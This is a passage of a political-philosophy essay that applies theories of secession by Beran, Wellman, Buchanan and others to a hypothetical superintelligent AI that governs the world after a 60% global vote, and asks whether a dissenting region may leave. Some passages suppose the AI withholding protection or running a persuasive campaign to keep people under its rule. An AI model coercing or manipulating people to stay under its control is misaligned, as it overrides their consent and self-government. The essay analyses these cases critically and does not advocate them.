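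If the region had half a percent of humanity and a tenth of the world's copper, Beran's resources condition would allow the AI to refuse to let it leave, although its people aren't responsible for where the copper lies. Bossacoma Busquets (2019), in *Morality and Legality of Secession*, proposes a less drastic solution, a tax on secession for better-off nations. That theory gives the right to secede only to minority nations, partly to prevent endless fragmentation, but a region that wasn't a nation could also pay the tax. Freeman notes Beran's worry that a seceding group and the state it leaves might strike a bargain that is unfair to outsiders. Under a world authority there are no outsiders, so the bargain would only have to be fair to the region and the remainder.

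### Leaving a government that has no border

The enclave condition is the hardest to apply. Taken literally, it would forbid every secession from a world authority, even by people the authority was massacring, because the authority would surround any region that left. Beran wrote the condition to exclude some awkward cases, so it makes sense to ask what made them awkward.

An AI that can run the world can route cables and flights around one region, so it matters little here that an enclave can get in the way of the surrounding country's roads and power lines. The enclave is also weak, because it depends on its neighbour for every import and every journey abroad. This problem is worse under a world authority than under any state, since even Lesotho, which South Africa surrounds, can appeal to other governments.

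The people who run this risk, however, are mostly the people who want to leave. It would be odd for the AI to refuse them because it might blockade them afterwards, when it could guarantee them passage instead. The supporters left in the region never accepted the risk, but guaranteed passage would help them too. The condition therefore seems to support a demand for transit rights more than a ban on leaving.

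Beran seems to have relaxed the enclave condition. In his 1998 paper, he imagines repeated votes in the former Yugoslavia and thinks many Serbian communities in Croatia and Bosnia would have joined Serbia. He accepts that some states may end up containing independent microstates and pockets of land that belong to another state. The district would be a pocket of this kind if it lay in the middle of the region. The region couldn't keep the district by appealing to the enclave condition, because the AI could have used the same condition to keep the region.

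Accepting enclaves makes more pressing the old objection that a world run on Beran's principle might never stop dividing. Mavric warns of limitless fragmentation and of groups threatening to leave to get a better bargain. According to Freeman, Beran replies that secession is almost never justified if it leads to war, though if its opponents start the war, they are to blame. Otherwise, Beran thinks the case for freedom outweighs the objection, and he expects self-interest to stop most groups from splitting off. He adds that states can prevent demands for secession by making concessions.

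In the example, self-interest might lead places to return to the AI but not to leave it. Few small towns would want to leave, because they would lose whatever the AI provides. Returning would involve no such loss, so parts of the independent region might rejoin one after another. The AI could speed this up by offering generous benefits to any district that voted to return. Nothing on Beran's list forbids such offers, and over a few decades they could undo the secession without force.

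### Gauthier and willing partners

The philosopher David Gauthier defended a similar right ten years after Beran. He begins his essay *Breaking up* (1994) by remarking that only Buchanan had treated secession systematically enough to have a theory of it, which is somewhat unfair to Beran. Gauthier finds Buchanan's right to secede too narrow. Webb groups Gauthier with Beran because both appeal to a right to associate, or stop associating, by consent.

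Gauthier emphasizes mutual willingness, arguing that people may form a political association with others who want to form one with them. A suitor's wish to marry doesn't oblige the other person to accept, and the rest of the union likewise has no claim to the region just because it wants to keep it. The region also can't insist on staying in a union, or on keeping the parts it likes, if the others are unwilling. Both Gauthier and Beran want the terms of separation to be fair. *Secession and Political Capacity* notes that their fairness limits require more than leaving both sides able to govern themselves.

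This way of putting it fits a case like Quebec better than it fits the example. Quebec separatists don't want to share a state with the rest of Canada. The AI's opponents in the region object to the ruler, and may have nothing against the rest of humanity, over three billion of whom voted the same way they did. Under a world authority, they can escape the ruler only by giving up political association with almost everyone on Earth, including people they would happily share a government with. The AI's supporters in the region also lose their association with its supporters elsewhere, which both groups wanted.

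### Birch's objection

The political scientist Anthony Birch answered Beran in the same year and journal with "Another Liberal Theory of Secession". Birch thought a region needs one of four special circumstances to justify leaving a democracy. The state may have taken the region in by force, and its people may have refused full consent ever since. The government may have seriously failed to protect their basic rights and security. The democratic system may have failed to protect the region's legitimate interests, because representation is biased or because the executive ignores it. Or the government may have broken an explicit or implicit bargain that protected the region from being outvoted on something essential.

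Freeman treats Birch as a remedial theorist, and much of Birch's list resembles Buchanan's. But Birch is also concerned with representation, which none of Buchanan's three grounds covers, and this might help the region. The subjects of an AI that governs without representatives are even less able to protect their interests than an outvoted minority in a parliament, although Birch had democracies in mind and the AI has no representative system that could be biased.

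The circumstance about force might also help, if bringing the region under the AI against its vote counts as taking it by force. Beran's side could also use this circumstance against Birch. If a region's continuing refusal to consent matters after a conquest, consent must matter to some extent in itself, and Birch would have to explain why it stops mattering when the state acquired the region peacefully.

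Beran replied to Birch in 1988, in "More Theory of Secession", and did not move to a remedial view. In his 1998 paper, he still held that political unity must be voluntary and that territorial groups may define themselves. The two would disagree most plainly about a region whose state has done nothing wrong, because Beran would not require the region to have a grievance before seceding, as Birch would.

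Defenders of Beran's view often compare secession to divorce, because a wife can leave a decent husband without proving cruelty. Pavlović answers that courts handle divorces under settled laws, whereas secession usually happens with almost no law to govern it. A superintelligent authority could supply the laws and the court, but it would then be judging a case in which it was a party. Secession also differs from divorce in that it can force millions of other people to change governments.

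### Opponents who live in the wrong place

The most serious problem for Beran's view is that some opponents of the AI can't leave as a group. If eight billion people voted, 3.2 billion voted against the AI, and fewer than 1% of those opponents live in the region. Some of the others may live in regions that also voted no. But an opponent whose neighbours nearly all voted yes has no majority to leave with, even though they have consented no more than the people of the region have.

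Newdick argues that on a consistent consent theory, a person owes obedience only if they have agreed to it themselves. Letting a majority consent for everyone gives up one of the main reasons for starting from consent. (Wellman drops consent as the basis of the right to secede because he thinks it is incompatible with political stability.) Beran can say that repeated votes come as close to universal consent as politics allows. But if consent is a right, every unwilling person has a complaint, even if there are fewer of them than before. If the aim is instead only to reduce their number, the region's case rests on 28 million being more than 12 million, and the AI can ask why the number of unwilling people should matter more than the number of lives it saves.

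Beran's 1987 book proposes a dissenters' territory for people whom voting can't help, where those who refuse membership of the state could go. This adds a little to the option of emigrating in a world of many states, but under a world authority it would be an individual's only way out. If one in twenty of the AI's opponents moved there, it would need room for 160 million people, four times the population of the region. The region could offer itself as the territory, but the newcomers would then change the majorities its independence depended on.

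Klosko thinks the proposal deserves little discussion because Beran gives few details of what such a place would be like. A choice between consenting and moving there also seems to have all the faults of a choice between consenting and emigrating, with an added stigma.

Beran believes that hard choices like this can still produce real consent. He gives the example of a patient with a fatal illness who promises to obey a hospital's rules in return for treatment. The promise binds the patient, even though the alternative was death. Klosko agrees, but only because the hospital didn't cause the illness. If a staff member had infected the patient to extract the promise, the promise would be worthless. Likewise, a state that tells people to consent or leave has created their predicament.

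The AI would resemble the honest hospital if it offered protection from a danger that existed anyway, such as a war between nuclear powers. If the only danger was what the AI would do to people who refused it, the consent of those who accepted would be no more valid than the infected patient's.

Klosko also discusses a gentler arrangement from the political theorist Michael Walzer, to which Beran refers his readers. People who decline to consent stay where they are, as something like resident aliens in their own country. They lose the vote and in return have lighter military duties. Klosko objects that they still have to obey the law and pay taxes, so their most important obligations must come from something other than consent. If nobody could vote the ruler out, those who declined would also differ very little from those who consented, because having a vote would matter so little.

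## Wellman's view that any region able to govern itself may leave

Christopher Wellman reaches a conclusion close to Beran's without relying on consent. He argues that a group may secede, even if nobody has wronged it, as long as both the group and the state it leaves can still do what governments are for. The region in the invented example would probably meet this condition, because 40 million people are enough to run a country. But they might not be able to keep themselves safe in a world dangerous enough to make people want a superintelligent ruler.

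### Why a state may rule people who never agreed to it

Wellman firmly defends states, which is unusual for someone so willing to break them up. Christopher Morris retells the story behind this defence in a review of *A Theory of Secession*. Antonio picks up a hitchhiker, Bathsheba, and agrees to take her to the next town and no farther. They find violent gangs running the town, and she begs him to drive on. He has to, although he never agreed to it and has no special tie to her, because she is in great danger and helping her is only a small burden. Wellman thinks citizens are in Antonio's position. Only a state can protect people from such violence, so it may make each person obey, since refusing would leave others in danger.

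Wellman argues in *A Theory of Secession* (2005) that a state needs unbroken territory to keep the peace. He sees the appeal of letting individuals leave a state freely, since nobody would call it religious freedom if people could leave their childhood church only when it mistreated them. But if leaving a state were as easy as leaving a church, the state would soon consist of scattered households and couldn't keep the peace in the territory between them. He also doesn't think that elections supply the missing consent, because no ballot offers the option of having no government. He therefore accepts limits on freedom of association in order to keep the state.

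That argument relies on human governments being unable to keep the peace among neighbours when some of them have opted out. If an AI could do so, even on a street where every second house had opted out, Wellman would lose much of his reason for refusing individuals the right to leave, and his view would be closer to Beran's. He would still have some reason, because the households that opted out would have no common judge to settle quarrels with their neighbours.

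Morris doubts that a duty like Antonio's can justify all the powers that states claim. It might allow a state to force people to help prevent violence, but Morris finds it hard to see how it would cover subsidies for universities or give anyone general authority over a territory. Similarly, an emergency duty might let the AI inspect the region's laboratories for deadly viruses without letting it decide what the region's schools teach.

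### When a border may move

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wellman argues in *A Defense of Secession and Political Self-Determination* (1995) that the existing state has a claim to its land because it needs the land to perform its functions. If the people on one part of the land could perform those functions themselves, the state doesn't need that part, and its claim to keep it is in doubt. The border can then move without anyone losing the benefits of government, and Wellman thinks the inhabitants' wishes should decide where it goes.

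Wellman develops this into a theory with three conditions in his 2005 book and in a 2009 book with Andrew Altman. A majority in the territory must vote to leave. The new state must be able and willing to perform the political functions, which are what a government must do to be legitimate, above all keeping the peace and protecting basic rights. What is left of the original state must still be able to perform them as well. The requirement that both states be able to do so is the viability condition.

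Wellman's dissertation, *Liberalism, Self-Determination, and Secession* (1994), compares the right to secede to the right to drive. The law sets a minimum age for drivers and requires anyone old enough to pass a test. Similarly, a state may limit secession to groups of a certain size and ask them to show that they can govern in a stable, efficient and liberal manner, though they don't have to govern as well as the state does.

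If all 28 million opponents voted to leave, the region would have its majority. The region is big enough to run a state, and the remainder would be very unlikely to collapse, because the AI would still rule 99.5% of humanity. The remainder might have a complaint if the region endangered everyone else by leaving or took resources that others needed. By the same reasoning, the district of 2 million could probably return to the AI, because the AI would perform the political functions there and the other 38 million people could still run a state.

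Kim Angell and Robert Huseby point out in *Secession and Political Capacity* that Altman and Wellman's 2009 book takes its list of basic rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The list includes health care and education but omits the article on democratic government, because Altman and Wellman don't think democracy is a human right. An AI that nobody can vote out could therefore be fully legitimate on their theory, though probably not on Buchanan's. Altman and Wellman would still allow the region to leave it.

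Wellman defends the right to secede but doesn't recommend that anyone use it. He suspects that people would generally do better if states formed larger unions, and he compares himself to someone who defends no-fault divorce while believing that too many couples split up. He could think a region foolish to leave a world authority and still hold that nobody may stop it. He also predicts that groups will not vote to secede once governments respect their right to do so. Morris found this prediction optimistic in the years after 9/11, when he expected small states to be more vulnerable to bullies and large states to refuse any secession that would weaken them.

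### Why a better ruler may not simply take over

Wellman's argument depends on self-determination being valuable, which he admits he assumes rather than proves. But he uses the case of a benign annexation to try to show that most people already accept this assumption.

Wellman's dissertation rejects the purely functional account of the state, on which good government alone gives a state its claim to territory, partly because it would allow coercive annexations that seem clearly wrong. If Austria protected its citizens' rights well and Switzerland did it slightly better, this account would let Switzerland take over Austria, provided it did so without bloodshed. The Austrians would have no valid complaint, though most people think they would have one. According to Morris, the 2005 book adds that nobody can explain why colonizing people would be wrong even if it improved their lives without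 appealing to respect for a group's self-determination. Wellman concludes that a group's claim to run its own affairs can hold even when everyone would be better off if outsiders ignored it.

Angell and Huseby observe that if Catalonia were already independent, very few people would want Spain to annex it against the Catalans' will. They think the reasons against annexing it are much the same as the reasons for letting it leave. Whether Spain annexed Catalonia or refused to let it leave, it would be ruling people who could govern themselves and wanted to.

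Someone could object to annexation without accepting a right to secede, because annexation abolishes a working government, whereas refusing a secession leaves existing institutions in place. They could also give a different explanation of why annexation is wrong. *The Irrelevance of History* defends a purely functional theory and argues that it can explain why one particular state should rule a given territory, even when another state might want to annex it. Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, describes an "instrumentalist" view on which colonial rule had to end because colonial powers governed unjustly. That reason would not apply to a perfectly just empire.

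Webb thinks the annexation argument is circular. Annexation presumably seems wrong because it violates self-determination, so Wellman can't use it to show that self-determination matters. Webb is right that the case won't persuade anyone who sees nothing wrong with a peaceful Swiss takeover. But people who do object to it need to explain why, and Wellman's explanation is a natural one.

If the region was an independent country before the founding vote, the world authority's rule over it closely resembles a benign annexation. The region had a working government and its people voted no, but a more competent ruler took over. Unlike in an ordinary annexation, most of humanity voted for the takeover, though a referendum in Switzerland wouldn't normally give the Swiss a claim to Austria. If the region was only a province of a country that voted yes, it hasn't lost a state of its own, and its case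 depends on the disputed step from a right against annexation to a right to secede.

The gap in competence between the AI and the region's politicians would be far wider than the gap between Switzerland and Austria. Altman and Wellman discuss competence through the example of two parents whose neighbours know much more about education. The neighbours would make better decisions about the children's schooling, but they are not entitled to overrule the parents. They shouldn't even count their better judgment as a reason to do so, unless the parents are negligent.

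The parent of a grown child may be a closer comparison for a benevolent AI. A mother may see that her thirty-year-old son is about to put his savings into a restaurant that will fail. She is wiser than he is, she loves him, and she would probably run his life better. But her authority ended when he became competent to run his own life, and he didn't have to be as wise as she was for that. This fits Wellman's argument in *Rights and Resistance* (2025) that people's moral dominion over their own affairs limits what a state may do to them.

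The son, however, risks only his own savings, whereas the region's majority would also be deciding for the 12 million people who voted for the AI and for every child in the region. Suppose 300,000 people die there each year and the AI's medicine would prevent 60,000 of those deaths. Under Wellman's test, the region has to protect its people adequately, and by the standards of existing countries it would. A supporter of the AI whose daughter died of a disease it could have cured would still have a complaint, though a weaker one if the new state let its people use the AI's hospitals.

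### Could the region protect itself?

Morris complains that Wellman doesn't say how well a state must perform its functions. This omission matters little for most secessions, since Scotland, for example, could clearly run courts and hospitals. But under a world authority, the standard required could determine whether a region may secede.

Suppose that anyone with a modest laboratory can make a virus deadlier than smallpox, or that hostile AIs attack power grids and water supplies, and that only a superintelligence, which the region lacks, can stop these attacks in time. Wellman wrote about ordinary states, so anyone applying his viability condition here must choose how to interpret it.

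What counts as adequate protection depends on the threats people face. A town wall was once an adequate defence, but a government that offered only a wall today would be failing its citizens. The region easily passes by today's standard, since no existing government can reliably stop an engineered pandemic and nobody thinks France is illegitimate for that reason. But Altman and Wellman describe human rights as protections against the standard threats to a decent life in modern society, and in this world those threats would have changed.

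The region might not qualify if it has to be able to cope with the dangers it would actually face. Suppose an attack came once every ten years and killed 5% of an unprotected population. The region would lose 2 million people each time, or an average of 200,000 a year on top of its ordinary deaths. That isn't adequate protection by any reasonable standard. No other region could manage alone either, so on this reading no region could leave.

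The standard should rise with the danger, though, and not with the AI's skill. Otherwise the AI could make secession harder each year just by improving. If it cured every cancer, a region with ordinary hospitals would be no worse at treating cancer than Canada is now, and it would be odd to say the region had become unfit to govern itself.

Angell and Huseby would also say that much of the danger shouldn't count. Altman and Wellman hold that a colonial power can't defeat a colony's claim by withholding the money the colony needs to show that it can govern itself. Angell and Huseby infer that unjust behaviour by others is irrelevant to a group's capacity. If it counted, they point out, a state could stop a region from leaving by threatening to poison its own citizens' drinking water, because the region may leave only if the rest of the state stays viable.

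This is convincing when the injustice is the AI's own. If the AI had confiscated the region's vaccine factories, it couldn't then cite the region's weakness to justify continuing to rule it. But Angell and Huseby go too far if they mean to ignore everyone's crimes. The gangs in Bathsheba's town also acted unjustly, and Wellman justified the state as protection from them. If crime didn't count, a government with no police could pass the test. It would also be strange to count a virus from bats against the region but not the same virus released by a terrorist.

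Even if Angell and Huseby are right that the region keeps its right to secede, that right is only pro tanto. They quote Altman and Wellman, who say the right "ought to give way" if exercising it would endanger global peace and human rights.

The AI's ban on rivals is harder to judge. The region may be unable to protect itself because the authority won't let it build its own superintelligence. If the ban exists only to keep the AI in power, it resembles the colonial power's trick, and the AI can't use the region's weakness as an argument against secession. If a second superintelligence would endanger everyone, the AI does nothing wrong by forbidding it, and the region's weakness counts against its claim to secede.

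### Buying protection from the authority

The region might not need its own superintelligence if it could buy protection from the AI. Angell and Huseby argue that a state can meet the viability condition with services it doesn't produce. They imagine Jeff Bezos turning one of his warehouses into Amazonia, a state of a hundred citizens, and flying them abroad for medical treatment or hiring private tutors for them. Monaco covers less than two square kilometres, but nobody doubts that it can provide for its inhabitants. Aran, a Pyrenean community of about 10,000 people who mostly oppose Catalan independence, might share hospitals and schools with other small communities. If relying on outsiders disqualified a group from statehood, it would disqualify many existing states. Even large countries depend on one another for medicines, although the United States and Japan come close to supplying themselves.

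This seems the most reasonable way to apply Wellman's condition. The region would have to protect its people from the dangers they really face, but it could get that protection from anyone. However, only the AI would be able to sell it. If the United States closed its borders to Amazonia, other countries could still offer their services, and Angell and Huseby think it would be wrong for the United States to block them. The AI could decline to sell without blocking anyone, and Angell and Huseby leave open whether states have a duty to help others become viable.

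Wellman's story about Antonio suggests that the AI would have such a duty. The people of the region would be in great danger, and protecting them would take a superintelligence little effort. Antonio can't leave Bathsheba with the gangs, even if she won't let him run her life. The AI might reply that it already offers protection to anyone who stays under its rule. That would be a good answer if it couldn't protect people without ruling them. If it could, its duty to help would give it no reason to rule, and refusing to sell would look more like an attempt to force the region to stay.

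How far the AI could protect a region without governing it depends partly on the technology. The AI could send vaccines and warnings of attacks while the region kept its own courts, schools and taxes. Countries already rely on allies for much of their defence and remain independent. But if the AI had to watch every laboratory, check every order for DNA and read all the region's computer traffic, the region would still be under much of the government it had voted to leave.

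If protection can be bought, it is also harder to say how small a state can be. Altman and Wellman expect the viability condition to prevent "hyper-balkanization", in which pockets of independent territory form inside larger states. Angell and Huseby reply that it wouldn't even stop a hermit from seceding. She is already educated, may refuse medical treatment like any competent adult, and has enough food and water on her own land. If other people leave her alone, she can protect her own rights, and her state has no other members. They conclude that Wellman's theory reduces to one based on individual consent, which he wanted to avoid.

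Angell and Huseby rather like this result, because it would let more people live under arrangements they chose and try new forms of politics. With an AI selling safety to anyone, towns and streets that could never have defended themselves would follow the hermit's example. Wellman could answer that a rule has to work when many people use it. One hermit does no harm, but a million households, each with its own laws, would need someone to settle disputes between them. On those grounds, his theory can still deny households the right to secede, though it isn't clear that it can limit the right to regions as large as 40 million people.

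### What liberal reason is there to leave?

Webb asks plebiscitary theorists what liberal reason a group could have for leaving a liberal state that already gives them as many rights and opportunities as they would have on their own. He defines a liberal state as a functioning democracy with equal rights for its citizens. Under that definition, an AI that nobody can vote out isn't running a liberal state, however well it treats people. The region therefore has an obvious liberal reason to leave, since it wants elections that decide who governs.

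The question arises again if voters can dismiss the AI but keep re-electing it. Webb considers the reply that people need different surroundings to live the lives they value, so some groups might flourish more in a state of their own. He answers that less drastic measures are usually enough. Gay people, for example, didn't need a gay state to get unjust laws repealed. But the AI's opponents in the region want human beings to make their laws, and no change in the AI's policies would give them that unless the AI gave up much of its power over them. Wellman would say they don't need such a reason. He thinks a competent group may leave without showing that life will be better elsewhere, just as a competent adult may leave home.

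Webb believes this commits Wellman to more than he wants. If secession is justified because it gives individuals more control over their lives, few groups in liberal states will qualify. If self-determination matters in itself, Webb argues, Wellman has no basis for excluding groups that would set up an illiberal state. Yet according to Webb, Wellman does exclude them in the 2005 book, where he bars groups from seceding to create a state that is less just or less democratic.

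Wellman's commitments to self-determination and basic rights fit together better than Webb allows, because Wellman supports self-determination only where basic rights remain secure. Webb is probably right that this condition leaves fewer groups with a right to secede, since many separatist movements are conservative and some discriminate against women or religious dissenters. Wellman can accept that result, but it is a problem for Beran, who wants as many people as possible to live in political associations they have chosen.

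The American Civil War shows how the limit works. Wellman rejects all ten of Abraham Lincoln's objections to the secession of the South, but he still thinks the Union was justified in resisting. On his theory, slavery is the natural explanation for why resistance was justified, because a government that keeps millions of people as property isn't protecting basic rights. The AI could likewise refuse to let the region go if the new state planned to imprison the AI's supporters or let fathers choose their daughters' husbands.

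Fear that the region might turn oppressive is a weaker reason to stop it from leaving. Webb discusses the worry that an illiberal group, once independent, might prevent its members from leaving. He compares keeping everyone in the union for that reason to stealing a man's car so that his reckless son can't steal it later. The AI could let the region leave on the condition that it keep its border open, and could offer a home to anyone who wanted to come back.

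In *Do Legitimate States Have a Right to Do Wrong* (2021), Wellman also argues that the value of collective self-determination doesn't give even a legitimate state a right to commit injustices. A newly independent region that governed decently but shut the AI's supporters out of public jobs could remain legitimate and still have no right to that policy.

Wellman's ban on creating a "less just" state makes more sense when applied to a region that would deny people their rights than to one whose judges make human mistakes. Suppose the superintelligent ruler's courts convict one innocent defendant in 100,000 and the region's human judges would convict one in 100. The new state would be less just in an obvious sense. But if that were enough to block secession, no group could ever leave a ruler that governs better than the group would, and Switzerland's superior government would count against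 Austrian independence after all.

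## Whether a world vote gives the authority a claim to a region that voted no

Buchanan, Beran and Wellman all start with a state that already governs a territory and a group that wants to take part of it away. That fits Canada and Quebec, but it doesn't fit a world authority just after its founding vote. The AI hasn't governed anyone yet and the region still has the government it had before the vote, so it is the AI's supporters who want to change who rules the region.

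This affects who has to justify themselves. Remedial theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, presumes that states recognized under international law have valid claims to their land, so secessionists must show an injustice. Immediately after the vote, that presumption protects the old states against the AI. Among choice theorists, Wellman puts the burden of proof on anyone who would deny a group self-determination. Daniel Philpott agrees, and according to Catala he thinks a group's claim to a territory just means that the group governs it justly. The AI can't meet that standard before it has governed anything.

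Both kinds of theory therefore seem to require the AI to justify its rule over the region before the region has to justify refusing it. The region would lose this advantage after twenty years of good government, because the AI would then be the established order and a follower of Buchanan would ask the region for its reason to leave. At the start, though, the AI needs some claim to the region, and the obvious one is that most of humanity voted for the AI.

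### Whose land and whose vote

The legal scholar Lea Brilmayer (2015) observes in *Secession And The Two Types Of Territorial Claims* that people usually judge secessionists by whether they are a "people" distinct enough from the rest of the population. In a 1991 article, she had argued that secession is a dispute over territory. Secessionists take land that a state claims, so they need a claim to that land, however distinct they are. *Secession, Group Rights and the Grounds of Political Obligation* reports that she thinks they must show that someone wrongly took the land from them.

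Buchanan thinks this is too strict. His counterexample is a group of Polish Jews who fought between 1941 and 1945 to hold a sanctuary in German-occupied Poland. Defending themselves against extermination was enough to give them a claim to the land, so their case didn't rest on an earlier one.

Even if Buchanan is right about that, Brilmayer's main point weakens both sides' claims in the invented example. Neither the 28 million opponents' dislike of a machine ruler nor the 4.8 billion supporters' wish for one is a claim to land. Catala makes a similar objection to Wellman's comparison between seceding and driving. Being able to drive well doesn't entitle anyone to somebody else's car. She is criticising secessionists who rely on their ability to govern, but an AI could make the same mistake by claiming territory because it governs brilliantly.

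The AI's supporters might answer that the Earth belongs to humanity, and humanity has voted. Catala discusses a version of this argument for states, Buchanan's view that a territory belongs to its people and the state only manages it for them. Catala points out that this could mean either that all the citizens own the whole territory together or that each part belongs to the people who live there. On the first reading, people in Toronto have a say over Quebec because they and Quebecers belong to the same political union. Humanity had no such union before the founding vote, so the vote can't get its authority from shared ownership that would exist only after it.

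Someone could argue instead that people owned the Earth in common before there were any states. That would give everyone else a complaint if the region had taken more than its share, but it wouldn't obviously give them the right to choose the region's government.

The choice of electorate raises the same difficulty. The AI wins with 60% of the vote worldwide but loses with 30% in the region. Both counts are accurate, and another vote couldn't settle which one matters, for the reason Jennings gave. A worldwide electorate does have the advantage of including every human being.

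Even that advantage might not settle who counts as a voter. The Forethought note on world government warns that rapid population growth will become possible after AGI, through artificial wombs or digital citizens. If each person had one vote, the country that grew fastest could seize power, so the note proposes fixed voting weights for countries instead. In the example, the AI won by 4.8 billion votes to 3.2 billion. If two billion digital citizens had also voted no, it would have lost by 5.2 billion to 4.8 billion, so someone has to decide before the vote whether to count them.

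How the vote takes place also matters. Officials reported that 95% of voters in Crimea's 2014 referendum chose to join Russia. Catala objects to the referendum's haste, the propaganda and the military occupation, but not to the rest of Ukraine having no vote. An AI capable of governing the world could presumably run an extremely persuasive campaign, and if it had done so, the 60% vote would be much weaker evidence of what people wanted.

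### Whether voting is consent

The AI could tell the region that it must accept the result because it took part in the vote. Wellman's argument that elections don't supply consent is a good answer to this. The argument applies even to people who vote for the winner, because they couldn't choose to be exempt either. He compares the voter to a woman whose abductor asks whether she would rather be shot or stabbed. If she says "shot", she hasn't consented to being shot, and she can't escape by refusing to answer.

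The founding vote was better than an ordinary election in one respect, because people could vote against having the AI at all. But no person or region could vote for an exemption. If the AI won worldwide, the 28 million opponents and the 12 million supporters would all get it, however they voted and even if they didn't vote. The supporters got what they wanted, but on Wellman's argument their votes didn't bind them to keep it.

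The argument rules out only a defence of the AI's authority based on consent, and Wellman doesn't think governments need consent. It would fail if the region's government had signed a treaty before the vote promising to accept the result, and could have stayed out by not signing, because the region would then have freely consented.

### The case for deciding together

A serious argument for the authority's claim is that when a danger threatens everyone, everyone should decide together what to do about it. Suppose people held the founding vote because anyone with a modest laboratory could start a plague. A family in Lagos would be at risk from a laboratory in the region, so it seems unfair to say that the region's policy is none of their business. The region's people had the same vote as anyone else, and half a percent of humanity shouldn't be able to overrule the rest.

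The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has a related worry about constitutions that include a right to secede. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks discontented minorities would stop doing the hard work of persuading other citizens, because they could leave whenever they lost or use the threat of leaving as an effective veto over majority rule. A region might refuse to join the world authority until it got twice its share of the AI's medicines. If other regions did the same, the last to join could hold out for the most.

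However, Beran and Wellman would give the region an exemption, not a veto that would stop anyone from having the AI. The other 99.5% of humanity could still have the ruler that most of them chose. A few people would be ruling the many only if the AI couldn't do its job without governing the region. The objection that a region could threaten to hold out for more is stronger, but it applies to extortion, and the region in the example is asking only to be left out.

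The political theorist Markus Patberg describes three positions in a similar argument among Europeans over Brexit. "Sovereigntists" thought the decision was Britain's alone and asked only whether Britain had run its referendum properly. Others argued that leaving changed the status of every EU citizen, so all Europeans should have had to approve it. Some of them thought that even this approval wouldn't make leaving legitimate, because it would deprive people on both sides of a shared way to govern their common problems. A third group objected that British citizens would lose rights that no majority could take from them.

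Patberg isn't satisfied with any of these arguments. He thinks the sovereigntists treated leaving the EU like cancelling a club membership, although belonging to the EU may have created new obligations to other people. To those who wanted all Europeans to decide, he replies that no country had ever signed away its right to leave. He adds that British citizens would lose their rights in a European structure they no longer belonged to, but would keep their basic rights and their own democracy.

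The argument that Britain never signed away its right to leave the EU applies even more strongly to a region that voted no, because Britain had at least agreed to join. But the EU is a voluntary association with a legal way out, while the founding vote set up an authority that is not voluntary and has no legal way out. The AI's supporters could therefore say that the comparison assumes members may leave the authority, which they deny.

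Patberg also argues that leaving a union is more than the reverse of joining it. By 2016 people had moved abroad, found work and started families, relying on their rights as EU citizens. This makes the case for giving everyone a say much stronger once a union has existed for a while. A region that refuses the AI on the first day disappoints the AI's supporters, but nobody has yet made life decisions that depend on the region's membership.

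The principle that everyone affected should decide also needs a way to account for how differently people are affected. A voter on another continent might become slightly safer if the AI ruled the region, while the region's people would lose their government. Giving both the same vote is simple but not obviously fair. The principle seems to justify a worldwide decision about dangerous laboratories more easily than one about who runs the region's schools.

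### Three ways the region might have come in

Suppose the region was an independent country of 40 million people, and the AI absorbed it although 70% of them voted no. Buchanan's theory is usually stricter than the other two, but it may allow this country to secede, because unjust annexation is one of his grounds for secession. *Secession, Group Rights and the Grounds of Political Obligation* quotes his remark that an annexed country which breaks away is only taking back "stolen property". That reasoning would apply even if the AI had governed the country well.

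The AI would have to show that it took the country justly, and existing law wouldn't help it do so. According to *The Virtues of Bright Lines* (2019), lawyers have long understood the UN Charter's most important working rule to be that existing states' territory is inviolable. The Charter makes no exception for takeovers that most people in other countries voted for. The AI couldn't justify taking office by repealing the Charter afterward.

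The AI might have a stronger case if it argued that the old government was illegitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the annexation ground as the unjust taking of a legitimate state's territory. If the country had been a dictatorship that jailed its critics, its rulers had no good claim to the territory, though it is hard to see why its people should lose the country as well. The AI would also have a good answer if the country had freely signed a treaty to accept the result of the world vote. Without an answer of this kind, the annexation ground seems to apply, and the country could leave if the AI refused every other remedy.

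Such a country might not even call this secession. According to Torroja Mateu, states originally agreed on a right to restore sovereignty and territorial integrity. The Baltic governments likewise said in 1991 that they were restoring states which had never lawfully ceased to exist. Restoring a country brings back its old borders, so on Buchanan's reasoning the district of 2 million that voted for the AI would have to leave with it. Beran would let the district vote to return to the AI.

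Beran and Wellman would both readily allow the country itself to secede. For Beran, it is enough that its people never consented to the AI. For Wellman, the country must be able to govern itself, and one that did so until recently probably still can, unless the dangers it faces have become much worse.

A province has a weaker case under Buchanan's theory. Suppose the region belonged to a country of 100 million. The AI won 12 million votes in the region and 45 million among the 60 million people elsewhere in the country, so the country joined with 57 million in favor. Only the country gave up sovereignty, because the province had none. *The Virtues of Bright Lines* explains that the UN order presumes a state expresses the self-determination of everyone in its territory. On that presumption, the country's vote to join also counts as the province's consent.

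The province could reply that a state which only manages land for its people has no right to give it away. An agent who manages a block of flats can rent out the flats but normally can't give them away. Handing a country to an AI that nobody can remove looks more like giving it away than renting it out. But Buchanan would presumably say that the owners are the country's people as a whole, and 57% of them approved.

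The province's history might still give it grounds to secede. Buchanan's argument about stolen property also covers land that an earlier state took. His example is Bangladesh, which became part of Pakistan after the British Empire had conquered most of the subcontinent. If the country had conquered the province a generation before the founding vote, the AI would have received stolen land, however peacefully it took office. If the country had guaranteed the province its own parliament and courts, and the AI abolished them, the AI would arguably have broken an agreement it inherited.

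Beran and Wellman don't think a country could decide for one of its provinces whether to secede. If a majority in the province wants to leave and the province can govern itself, both would probably allow it to.

Catala thinks choice theorists are too quick to infer that a group owns a territory because it lives there. If everyone in Vermont moved to Death Valley, they would have a right to live there, but not to declare independence and take it out of the United States. She argues that a group gets a claim to its territory by cooperating there socially and politically for at least three or four generations. To secede, the group must also judge that the state doesn't represent its interests well enough.

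An old province with its own parliament could meet these requirements, but a region drawn for the founding vote by joining districts where the AI polled badly could not. Catala's requirement is also a problem for the AI, because humanity won't have spent three generations governing itself as a single body when the AI takes office. It is therefore unclear whether humanity would have the kind of claim to the region that Catala describes.

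Suppose that 70% of the region voted for the AI, and thirty years later 70% want to leave. Buchanan's theory gives them no unilateral right to do so, because nobody took their land and changing one's mind isn't an injustice. As Seymour notes, Buchanan has no objection to separation if both sides agree or the constitution allows it. Scotland is a roughly similar case, since its parliament agreed to union with England in 1707. The academic blog Crooked Timber (2007) pointed out that most popular discussion assumed Scotland could leave if the nationalists won a referendum, and that Buchanan's theory gives that assumption little support.

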